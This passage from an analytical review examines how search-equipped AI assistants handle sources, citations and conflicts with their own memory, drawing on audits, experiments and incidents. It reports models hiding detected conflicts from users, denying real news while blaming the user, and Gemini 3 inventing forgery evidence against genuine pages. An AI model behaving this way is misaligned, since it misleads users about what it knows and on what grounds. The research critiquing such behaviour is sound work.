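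More recently, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal feuds. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. The failures after publication matter more, because by then a search could have found the correction. A year earlier, Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) found that Google's summaries failed to recognise at least ten misleading video clips that the charity had already checked.

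An answer can also mislead when every fact in it is right. In *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, Jordaan (2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that subtly lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories. Accuracy scores like those laboratories publish would not reflect these failures.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are the clearest case of answers becoming more accurate but less well supported by their sources. The New York Times asked Oumi, which makes a model for checking claims against sources, to run 4,326 searches taken from SimpleQA. Oumi ran them in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that accuracy rose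 from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

Oumi's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), corrects the second pair of figures. They are shares of all answers, and they come from just 158 searches for which Oumi could obtain overviews and citations in both rounds. As shares of the correct answers, they are about 42% and 60%. The increase is too large to be due to chance alone. In the much larger set of 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess with Gemini 3, 57% of the correct answers contained at least one unsupported claim, close to the published number.

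The test was strict because a single unsupported claim was enough to fail an overview, even if the claim had nothing to do with the question. Overviews made three claims on average, and 67% of all the claims had support. Oumi's judge model also worked mainly from the passages that Google's links highlight, so it could mark a claim as unsupported when the support was elsewhere on the same page. Readers would probably find support for more of the claims than the judge did, but only if they read beyond the highlighted passages.

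One search was for the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. The overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three pages the overview linked to, a Facebook post by Marley's daughter didn't mention the opening, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia page gave both years. The honest response would have been to report the disagreement or look for a better source.

Google said that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. It prefers a smaller version of the test whose answers its own staff have checked. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions of the test differ by no more than about three points, which addresses the objection about errors but not the one about what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI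 chose SimpleQA questions that at least one model had failed, and that the study doesn't show whether people would have done better with ordinary search results. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 was wrong 28% of the time without search, and the company says that Overviews do better. These objections concern how often Overviews are wrong, and don't explain why support for the answers fell between two versions of Overviews tested on the same questions.

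### What readers do with the links

A link exposes an error only if someone follows it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Links still affect trust. In a survey described in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026), trust in AI answers depended on the news brands they cited. Publishers can also lose trust when an assistant gets their reporting wrong. The EBU report cites BBC research in which 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

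The best experiment on readers partly contradicts the critics. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 adults in the United States each rate nine AI answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). A third of the answers were right, a third slightly wrong and a third badly wrong. One group saw only the answers, another saw three Google results beside each answer, and the last ran its own search.

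| Average rating | Answer only | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly wrong | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Badly wrong | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more sceptical of false answers but not of true ones. If assistants' citations had the same effect, the critics would be wrong about how readers respond to them.

Citations probably work less well than the search results in the experiment. Google chose those results without regard to the answer, and about 91% of them contained the correct information, so they could contradict a false answer. When a search-equipped model gets something wrong, it has often relied on the same page that it cites, so the page confirms the error. Participants were also asked to judge accuracy, which gave them a reason to read the results that people at home may not have. They still rated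 answers that were slightly wrong above the middle of the scale. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Aslett and others showing that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make it seem more credible.

Another result suggests that companies may have little reason to make checking easier. People who saw search results rated the model lower overall (about 3.3, versus 3.55 for people who saw only answers), presumably because they noticed more of its mistakes.

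### How much the replies weaken the case

Defenders of search reply that testers choose hard or adversarial questions, which is true of NewsGuard but much less true of the EBU study. NewsGuard asks about falsehoods already in circulation and labels its audits "red team" analysis, so its 35% figure can't represent ordinary use. In the EBU study, excluding sourcing problems, 9% of the assistants' responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems, compared with 47% of responses about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. People ask both kinds of question, and they can't tell from the second kind of answer that they should be more careful with it.

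Products also change within months. Among responses that the BBC alone graded, 51% had significant issues in the first round and 37% did six months later. Companies have since replaced the models behind both results, so these percentages are weak evidence about today's assistants. But newer versions aren't always easier to check, as the AI Overviews study found, and in the BBC comparison refusals fell from 13 to one as quality improved.

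NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it benefits commercially from finding that chatbots can't tell good sources from bad ones. Its numbers therefore deserve less weight, particularly the headline comparison, for which it chose August. This interest doesn't seem to determine its results, though, since the chatbots did fairly well in the propaganda test it ran with NPR in 2026. More importantly, the finding about abstention doesn't depend on NewsGuard. It is supported by Joren and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, which would have preferred the opposite result.

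The evidence favours the critics' claim that search makes errors harder to see, though it doesn't show that search produces more errors in total. The connection between fewer abstentions and more wrong answers is well supported for models from 2024 and probable for newer ones. Unsupported citations are common enough that a link by itself is weak evidence for a claim. The effect on readers is the least certain part of the argument. To settle it, researchers would need to have people ask a current assistant their own questions, with search on for only half the participants, and let them click or ignore the links. If the participants with search ended up with fewer false beliefs, and were no more confident in the false ones they kept, the critics' main worry would be mistaken.

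## Whether a model should follow its sources or weigh them against what it knows

A model may have to choose between a page it has retrieved and its own memory, and either choice can be a mistake. The advice to put glue in pizza sauce came from following a page. A model that quotes the 100 ml liquids limit after retrieving Heathrow's current page is relying on outdated memory. Researchers disagree about which mistake to guard against, and about whether the model should make the choice without telling the user.

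### Three positions on deference

The oldest position is that a model should follow the text it receives. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, give two reasons. The first is that people expect answers to match the retrieved passage, and a system that ignores the passage is harder to interpret because users can't check its answers against it. The second is that passages can be newer than the training data, so a model that relies on them can keep up with facts that change. A third reason applies when someone has chosen the documents for the model. A hospital that loads its own guidelines into an assistant presumably wants answers from those guidelines, even where the model learned different advice in training.

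The opposing view is that a model should weigh the page against its memory, because pages are often wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) write in *ClashEval* that models "should not blindly repeat information presented in context" and should judge which is right when it conflicts with what they know. Pham and Tran cite a finding that 57% of web queries return paragraphs that contradict each other, and a model can't follow all of its sources when they conflict.

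More recently, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) argue for disclosure in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. When a user unknowingly gives a model a document containing an error, they think the model should point out the conflict, offer a correction, and make clear which claims come from the document and which from its own knowledge. The user can then check the claim before acting on it.

The methods engineers have built divide in much the same way. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists "context-faithful" methods, "memory-faithful" methods, and "source-distinguishing" methods, which present an answer from each source and let the user choose. Memory-faithful methods mainly defend against misinformation and noisy search results, and hardly anyone proposes ignoring pages in general.

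Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the user is asking. If they ask what a leaflet gives as the maximum dose of a drug, the right answer is the leaflet's figure, even if that figure is wrong. If they ask what the maximum dose is, they want the correct figure, and a model that states the leaflet's figure as fact despite having good reason to doubt it is making an unsupported claim. "According to the leaflet, 45 mg" would be honest in both cases, but in the second the user also needs to know that there is reason to doubt the figure.

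### Swapped names and fluent forgeries

Longpre and colleagues took questions paired with passages that contained the answer. They replaced every mention of the answer with another name of the same type, so that in one passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When they asked who the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. They tested versions of T5, a small model by today's standards, and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage.

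A model that Longpre and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, a large set of general questions, rarely gave the name substituted into the source passage more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a model they trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. The remaining answers matched neither name. When these are excluded, the original answer's share on questions from the training set rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

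A simple remedy, adding altered passages to the training data, cut the ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also raised accuracy on ordinary news questions, which the model had not trained on, from 21.4% to 25.8%. This is good evidence for following the text, because relying on the passage also helped with unaltered passages. But a model with this habit will also follow a false passage, and Longpre and colleagues accept that a model may have good reason to doubt an absurd one. When they replaced a number or date with a name or place, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. They describe this as partial, and perhaps accidental, protection against planted misinformation.

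Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models resisted these passages because the swaps were clumsy. A sentence that calls London the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument still points strongly to Washington. So they had ChatGPT write contrary passages from scratch. They recorded each model's answer to a question without any documents, then had ChatGPT invent evidence for a different answer. A separate model checked that the evidence supported the new answer. They also dropped any question on which the model changed its answer when shown its own explanation, since this suggested that its original belief was weak.

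The stubbornness almost vanished. On questions about people, places and works, when given two contrary passages and no supporting ones, ChatGPT kept its original answer 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%, excluding replies of "uncertain". With one passage on each side, the figures rose to 43% and 65%. GPT-4 still kept its answer half the time when there were twice as many contrary passages as supporting ones. Passage order mattered a lot for some models. Google's PaLM 2 kept its answer 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% when it came last, a difference that is hard to defend under any of the three positions.

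Xie and colleagues measured how readily models change their answers, not how well they choose between them, so these results don't show that the models were gullible. The prompt told the models to answer from the evidence, so they were partly following instructions when they did. Their answers from memory were also often wrong (ChatGPT got 44% of the questions about people, places and works wrong without documents), so a change of answer could be an improvement.

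Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, repeated the comparison on newer models with a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. These rates dropped to 85.1% and 84.0% when each model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, and the models kept their own answers more often on well-known subjects. The wording of the request had a larger effect. The five models nearly always followed the document when told to use only that, but when told to use their own knowledge they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Jeripity Venkata argues that the two earlier studies didn't contradict each other, because a passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original name, while a fluently written false passage does not.

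### Varying how wrong the page is

If a test contains only false passages, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring them. ClashEval therefore includes cases where the page is wrong and the model's memory is right, as well as the reverse. It has 1,294 questions on drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a page that contains the answer.

Wu and colleagues then altered the answer on the page, multiplying doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They changed names at three levels of absurdity, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". The table gives the percentage of answers for each model when exactly one of the two sources was right. The rows don't cover every outcome, because some answers matched neither source.

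| Model | Page wrong: kept its right memory | Page wrong: adopted the error | Page right: adopted the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 79.3 |

Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections from their sources equally often, but GPT-4o adopted errors from them almost twice as often. A model can evidently be more sceptical of bad pages without losing the benefit of good ones, which supports having models weigh sources against what they know.

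The models were less likely to adopt a source's answer the further it was from their own, and when they had given their own answer a high probability. Both tendencies are sensible, but they offer little protection against small errors. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the reference gave 30 mg. It accepted the correct page and an altered page that gave 45 mg, but rejected pages that gave 3, 12 and 300 mg. In medicine, the 50% error is probably more dangerous than the tenfold one, because a pharmacist would notice 300 mg.

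Wu and colleagues also tried a crude form of weighing. They ranked the probability of the model's answer without the page against its other answers without a page, did the same for its answer with the page, and kept whichever ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. The model kept wrong answers from memory more often, but it avoided more errors than it added.

These accuracy figures average the two kinds of conflict equally. Opus kept its own answer in 58.5% of the conflicts where its memory was right and accepted the page in 90.1% of those where the page was right, so it scored 74.3%. That average is fair only if pages and memory are right equally often in such conflicts. A model that always copied the page would score 50% on this measure. But if pages were right in nine of ten conflicts, it would score 90% and Opus only about 87%. The two would tie if pages were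 right in about 86% of conflicts. Wu and colleagues warn that their test contains far more errors than ordinary use, so it doesn't show whether pages from a real search engine would be right more or less often than that.

### When to commit to an answer

Pham and Tran's theory centres on this dependence. They score a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. An answer with probability q of being right therefore scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average. The best rule is to give the most probable answer when its q exceeds one half, which makes this average positive, and otherwise to abstain.

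The threshold comes from treating a wrong answer as bad as a correct answer is good. If a wrong answer were four times as bad, which seems closer to how a patient asking about a dose would weigh it, the model should commit only when q − 4(1 − q) is positive, which happens when q is above 80%.

Now let p be the share of contexts that are right, counting only contexts that give an answer. Suppose a method's behaviour doesn't depend on p. It might always follow the page, always trust memory, or compare the two in some elaborate way, but it does the same thing wherever a company deploys it. Its average score is then

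S(p) = p S(1) + (1 − p) S(0),

where S(1) is its score when every context is right and S(0) its score when every context is wrong. On a graph of score against p, this is a straight line. Someone who knew p could choose the best method for each value, and would score along the top edge of all the possible lines. That edge is a convex curve, meaning that it sags between its ends like a hanging rope, and no single line ever rises above it. A line can touch the curve at one end and still lie far below it at the other.

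The proof assumes that right contexts look the same everywhere, that wrong ones do too, and that only the proportion of each changes. This is plausible for two libraries of similar documents, but less so for the open web, where people who plant false pages try to make them look like true ones.

To judge a single conflict between a page and its memory, the model has to combine how often pages are right in such conflicts with the evidence in this case. Suppose, for example, that exactly one of the two is right and that the model has given the same answer every time it was asked. If that consistency is four times as likely when memory is right as when the page is right, the evidence favours memory by 4 to 1.

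If the page is right in two of every three conflicts in this setting, the odds start at 2 to 1 for the page. The evidence multiplies the odds for memory by four, giving 4 to 2 for memory, so memory is right with probability 4/6, or 67%. If the page is right in nine of every ten conflicts, the odds start at 9 to 1 for the page and become 9 to 4, so the page is right with probability 9/13, or 69%. The model should therefore commit to opposite answers in the two cases, even though the question, the page and the memory are the same. With the stricter 80% threshold, it should abstain in both.

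How often pages are right overall differs from how often they are right when they conflict with a model's memory. Suppose pages are right 95% of the time, memory is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the page is right in 19% of cases and only memory in 4%, so the page is right in about 83% of the conflicts where one source is right. If memory were also right 95% of the time, the page would be right in only half of those conflicts. As models' memory becomes more accurate, the fact that most pages are right becomes a weaker reason to trust the page in a conflict.

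A measure of how strongly a page disagrees with what the model knows doesn't indicate which of them is wrong. Some forms of contrastive decoding, a technique that amplifies the page's influence on the model's output, rely on this measure, so they do badly when the page is wrong.

### One question, four contexts

Pham and Tran built a benchmark called GRACE to test these predictions. Its contexts are lists of facts from Wikidata, a public database that links people, places and things. Each question has four versions of its context. The clean version has the original facts, and the broken version lacks one fact needed to reach the answer. In the wrong version, altered facts lead to a false answer. The competing version contains both the right facts and the altered ones. The question and the model's knowledge stay the same across versions, so any change in score must come from the context.

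The experiments tested thirteen existing methods on Llama 3.1 8B and nine of them on the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using 675 questions. Each method's score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These are some of the results for Qwen.

| Method | Clean | Broken | Wrong | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader, free to use both sources | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
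| FaithfulRAG, which answers from the context | 71.4 | 37.9 | −74.1 | 49.6 |
| USC, which picks the most consistent of several answers | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 |
| Astute RAG, which starts from memory | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
| GenRead, which ignores the context | 1.2 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Pham and Tran's system, with p set to 0.25 | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 |

No existing method did well on both clean and wrong contexts with either model, and on wrong contexts even the best of them only avoided losing much. Each method's score changes linearly with the share of clean contexts, so which one scores higher can depend on that share. If half the contexts are clean and half are wrong, the plain reader scores 3 and Astute RAG 16. If nine in ten are clean, the plain reader scores 57 and Astute RAG 35. They tie when about 65% are clean.

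Pham and Tran's system first has the model write short notes from memory six times, because learned facts tend to recur across attempts while guesses vary. A small trained component assigns each note a confidence score, and the model then drafts an answer that reports both what is in the context and what the model has learned. Another component estimates the probability of each candidate answer, adjusts it for p, and either commits to an answer or abstains. With p set to the true share of clean contexts, the system beat the best existing method by 26 points when a quarter of the contexts were clean and by 21 when half were.

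Most of the improvement in *Don't Pick a Winner: Knowledge Conflicts Need a Prior, Not a Rule* seems to come from the notes rather than the prior its title emphasizes. Without the notes, the system's overall score with Qwen fell from 45.3 to 23.6, about the same as the plain reader's. On questions that Qwen could answer unaided, the plain reader was right only 8.2% of the time when the context was wrong, compared with 67% when the notes were available. The plain reader was also allowed to use its own knowledge, but this usually didn't stop the wrong context from displacing answers that Qwen could give without it.

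The altered facts are also cruder than most errors on the web. George Washington is the false answer in 101 of the 675 wrong contexts, including one that lists him as a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. Leaving those questions out hardly changed the results, but a list of database facts is much easier to compare with memory than a page of persuasive prose.

### Who knows how often pages are right

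The user supplies p in Pham and Tran's system. Their main comparison sets it to the true share, which nobody running a search assistant knows. A law firm could estimate it for its own documents by checking a sample. A general assistant can't use one number, because the share must be very different for airport rules, celebrity rumours and drug doses. It would need a separate estimate for each kind of question and source, and making those estimates is most of the difficulty.

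A rough guess at p may be good enough, since Qwen's score on the full mixture of GRACE contexts stayed between 43.4 and 45.3 for any p from 0.1 to 0.5. A guess close to certainty does more harm. At p = 0.99, the system scored −63.7 on wrong contexts, no better than the plain reader.

The benefit of weighing sources also shrinks as pages become more accurate. When 90% of the contexts were clean, the system's lead over the best existing method was 3.5 points with Qwen, too small to distinguish from chance. So following the page is nearly as good as weighing it, and far simpler, if search engines return the right answer nine times in ten, but much worse if they do so six times in ten.

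The commit rule also needs reliable probabilities, and the system's probabilities didn't transfer well to a different dataset. Pham and Tran ran their system once, without further changes, on ClashEval, where 89% of the pages contained an altered answer. With Llama it beat the plain reader by 11 points, but GenRead did better still by ignoring the pages and abstaining on 62% of questions. The system had learned to judge lists of facts and was much too confident about passages of prose, giving its answers an average probability of 49% when only 18% were right.

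Weighing a source against memory doesn't help when the model doesn't know the subject. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong 60% of the time from memory, and the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain reader. Raising p to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8. ClashEval's news questions are an even clearer case: GPT-4o got 9% of them right from memory and 97% with the correct page. People often search for information the model can't have learned, and for those questions the follow-the-text position is right.

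Outdated memories are harder to handle than missing ones. Elbadry and colleagues found that models can be confident about facts that have since changed, so a model might treat its memory of the 100 ml limit as strong evidence against Heathrow's page. For facts that change, a model's confidence should count for less than the 4 to 1 in the example above.

### Telling the user about the conflict

A model can avoid some of these problems by reporting the disagreement, which it can do without knowing which side is right. Luo and colleagues tested whether current models do this unprompted. They chose 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that all five models could reliably answer, and generated a document arguing for a wrong answer to each. They also used two older sets of such conflicts. The models had to pick an answer and justify it in a few sentences.

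Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict, and on most question sets the models usually adopted the document's answer. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often. Gemini and the two open models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. That is a failure of honesty in a fairly strict sense, because the model had identified a reason for doubt and left it out of its answer.

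Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are least likely to catch on their own. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse high-stakes tasks, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error. The models themselves rated how plausible the documents were, and experts might rank them differently. The models had no instructions to report conflicts, and adding a single line to the prompt might improve the results considerably.

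Pham and Tran's system does have such instructions, and its results suggest what disclosure could achieve. When the context was wrong, the plain reader with Qwen gave a wrong answer without warning 69% of the time, compared with 11% for the system's two-part answers. The correct answer appeared somewhere in 64% of the system's outputs and 3% of the plain reader's. The comparison favors the system, because the plain reader had to give a short answer, with no room for a warning. The system also raised false alarms on 13% of clean contexts. Users who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings, and Pham and Tran did not test whether people read them.

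On this evidence, a model should weigh its sources when it knows the subject, and tell the user when a page contradicts what it knows. It should follow the page when it knows little about the subject or when the user has asked what the page says. The case for weighing is weakest where pages are nearly always right, and these experiments can't show how common that is because researchers planted most of the errors. A better test would collect conflicts that current search agents meet in ordinary use, establish the correct answers by hand, and compare agents told to follow the page, weigh it, or report both answers. If the agents that followed the page were wrong no more often than the others, following would be the best rule because it is the simplest.

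## When models keep to memory despite fresh evidence

Most experiments on knowledge conflicts give the model a page that contradicts its memory. In ordinary use, an assistant has to find that page first. It may not search at all, it may search only to support an answer it already has, or it may read good evidence and reject it. In each case the user gets an old or mistaken answer and can't tell which failure caused it. The failures need different fixes, since improving how a model uses what it reads won't help if it never opens a page.

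### Answering without a search

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 am Eastern time that day, Wired asked Perplexity and the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had done this. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes two of the replies. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", stated that Maduro was still in power, and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation had confused the user. Perplexity replied that no credible reporting or official records supported the premise. The AI critic Gary Marcus adds in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

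Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concludes that the fault lay in how ChatGPT decided whether to search. Searching costs money and slows the reply, so companies use automated routing to decide when to search, and they don't disclose how the routing works. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and given it fewer resources.

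The Tow Center argues that if a company advertises live search, its model's failure to search when asked a plain question about current events is "a product defect". Calling it expected behaviour makes users responsible for anticipating whether the model will search, a decision they can't see.

This is a good argument against blaming the cutoff alone, especially since two rival chatbots got the news right the same morning. But it doesn't prove that ChatGPT skipped the search on 3 January. The web held many more reports by the 5th, so an early search might have returned little. Republic World (2026) describes another test, published on 5 January, in which ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture but presented them as speculative and rejected the premise.

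The denials were worse than an admission of ignorance. Either product could have replied that it had no information after a certain date and had not looked for any. Perplexity's reply did say that Maduro was president "as of late 2025", but it also told the user what credible reporting showed, which implies that Perplexity had checked the current news. If it had not, the reply misled the user about what it was based on, while suggesting that the user had fallen for misinformation.

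One question on one morning can't show how common this is. *Look It Up* tested the decision to search on a larger scale, with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used 783 questions about dated facts old enough for a model to have learned them, and 288 about facts that had changed after the models' training. The questions about changed facts contained words such as "currently", and a simple Google query returned the right answer in the first one or two results. Each model could search up to twice per question but wasn't encouraged to.

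On the newer questions, *Look It Up* found that GPT-5 mini searched 87.5% of the time and Haiku 91.0%. Neither model answered any correctly without searching. GPT-5 mini got 68% right overall and Haiku 61%, so the skipped searches account for about 40% of GPT-5 mini's errors and 23% of Haiku's. These are high shares for questions that explicitly ask for current information.

The search rates are also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. GPT-5 mini searched on about 87% of the older questions too, almost the same rate as on the questions it could not answer from memory. Frequent searching was reasonable on the older set, because the model got only 52% of those questions right from memory. But searching equally often on both sets doesn't show that it can recognise when its knowledge is out of date. Haiku distinguished slightly more between the sets, searching on about 78% of the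 older questions.

On the older questions, search raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 52% to 85% and Haiku's from 41% to 75%. When GPT-5 mini searched, it corrected 295 answers it had got wrong from memory and got 33 wrong that it had answered correctly from memory. Haiku corrected 246 and got 26 wrong in the same way.

Calibration, meaning how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, got worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the two grew from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Haiku. *Look It Up* attributes this to overconfidence, but that can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 mini was right 85% of the time with search, so claiming complete certainty on every question would have produced a gap of only 0.15. Unless the calibration figures cover a different set of questions, the model must also have given low confidence to many right answers.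 Either way, its stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers to trust, even though more of them were right.

### What prompts a search

Companies could let a model search whenever it is unsure. In a simulation on the older questions, *Look It Up* found that searching only when the model's stated confidence fell below a threshold worked better than searching at random, and that accuracy peaked at a search rate well below 100%. But the answers to those questions don't change over time, and when facts do change, a model's confidence in its outdated answer is often too high to trigger a search.

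Whether a model searches also depends on how the question is worded. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) compared questions outside the models' knowledge with and without an explicit time cue, such as "2025", "November" or "recent". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98–99% of the questions with a cue and on 77–82% of the others. Mistral Small, which rarely searched, did so on 34% and 2%. The researchers defined the cues afterwards and detected them with a crude text filter, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. The pattern is still a problem for people who don't know that anything has changed, because they have no reason to mention a date when they ask, for example, whether a bottle of sun cream can go through security at Heathrow.

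Even without search, adding a date to the start of a prompt can lead a model to give more current answers. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), this brought out the newer fact in 61–81% of cases where an open model had learned it but defaulted to the outdated one.

Assistants differ widely in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tested several of them on the same 1,000 user prompts, and GPT searched on 14% while Claude searched on 83%. Many prompts need no search, so neither rate is obviously wrong, but the gap means that at least one of the two searches too often or too rarely. The share of ChatGPT conversations that lead to a search has risen steadily across topics, so skipped searches may be getting rarer. Search rates also depend heavily on the subject. Travel prompts triggered searches more often than health prompts, although medical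 advice also goes out of date.

### Searching for support

An agent that does search may only be looking for confirmation. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigates this with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require long browsing. A typical question gives obscure clues about, say, a college and the dates of its ceremonies, and asks for the college's name. Good scores are supposed to show skill at finding information.

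The researchers first tested six models without tools, giving them four attempts at each question and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. The models solved 26.1% on average, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5%. The researchers then took BrowseComp-Plus, a fixed library of documents with human labels marking those that support each answer, and removed all the supporting documents. When the models could search only the remaining documents, which were irrelevant or misleadingly similar, every model did worse than it had without tools. The average score fell to 6.2%, with MiniMax M2.5 dropping to 8.0% and Kimi K2.6 going from 25.5% to 2.3%.

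*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search as a "confirmation channel" for their own guesses and go wrong when they find no confirmation. The fall in scores alone doesn't show this, because a model that kept to its memory would have scored about the same as before, whereas these models gave up answers they could produce unaided. Giving up such an answer isn't always a fault. An agent that recalls a name, searches at length, finds nothing to support it and then declines to answer has behaved more honestly than one that asserts the name anyway. The score counts only right answers, so it doesn't distinguish abstaining from switching to a wrong answer.

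The logs are better evidence. For every query, the researchers traced where its key information had first appeared. In all the models they examined, more than half of the queries started from something in the model's own reasoning that no retrieved page had mentioned, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. They also measured how often models used a retrieved document that supported the answer, counting it as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

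Searching from a guess can be reasonable. A librarian with one of these questions would also think of a likely college and look it up, because the question contains no name to search for. The low rate at which models used the evidence is harder to excuse. Some documents may have supported only a clue that the model had already settled, and a model might return to a page after more than three rounds. But these exceptions would have to be very common to explain why models showed no sign of using two-thirds of the supporting evidence.

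To measure how well models search without help from memory, the researchers had people write 335 new questions, each depending on a fact published in the previous 90 days. The questions covered obscure facts about subjects such as software flaws, earthquakes, films and sports matches, and left out major news stories. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4–77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop ranged from 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2, which had the lowest BrowseComp score, to 36 points for Seed 2.0, which had the highest.

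Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, in similar time, so the two sets are about equally hard for people. The new set could still be harder for software, if agents have more trouble finding or opening newly published pages. But memory seems to be the main difference. On BrowseComp, agents answered a cluster of questions after only a few search rounds, as one would expect if they already had a likely answer in memory, and this cluster largely disappeared on the new questions.

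So a good score on an older search test partly measures what the model knew beforehand. Relying on memory is harmless when the memory is right, and quickly checking it is a sensible use of search. But if the memory is wrong or outdated, the agent may use its queries to look for support for its mistake and ignore the page that would correct it.

### Gemini 3 and the date

In the best-known case of a model rejecting evidence, Google's Gemini 3 would not accept that the year was 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had access to the model a day before its release in November 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, says that when he told the model it was 17 November 2025, it accused him of trying to trick it. Its pre-training data ended in 2024. He showed it news articles, images and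 search results, which it dismissed as AI-generated fakes. Karpathy, quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, said it even explained the "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were fake.

Karpathy then noticed he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the headlines he had given it, accepted the date and apologised.

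This is one person's account of one conversation, but it is unusually informative because the model rejected the news when a user pasted it in and accepted the same news when it retrieved it itself. Some suspicion of pasted material is reasonable, since people do feed chatbots fabricated articles and the model could not check with search off. The honest reply would have been that it could not verify the date. Instead, it listed signs of forgery in genuine pages. Inventing evidence for a conclusion it had already reached is a more serious fault than being wrong about the year.

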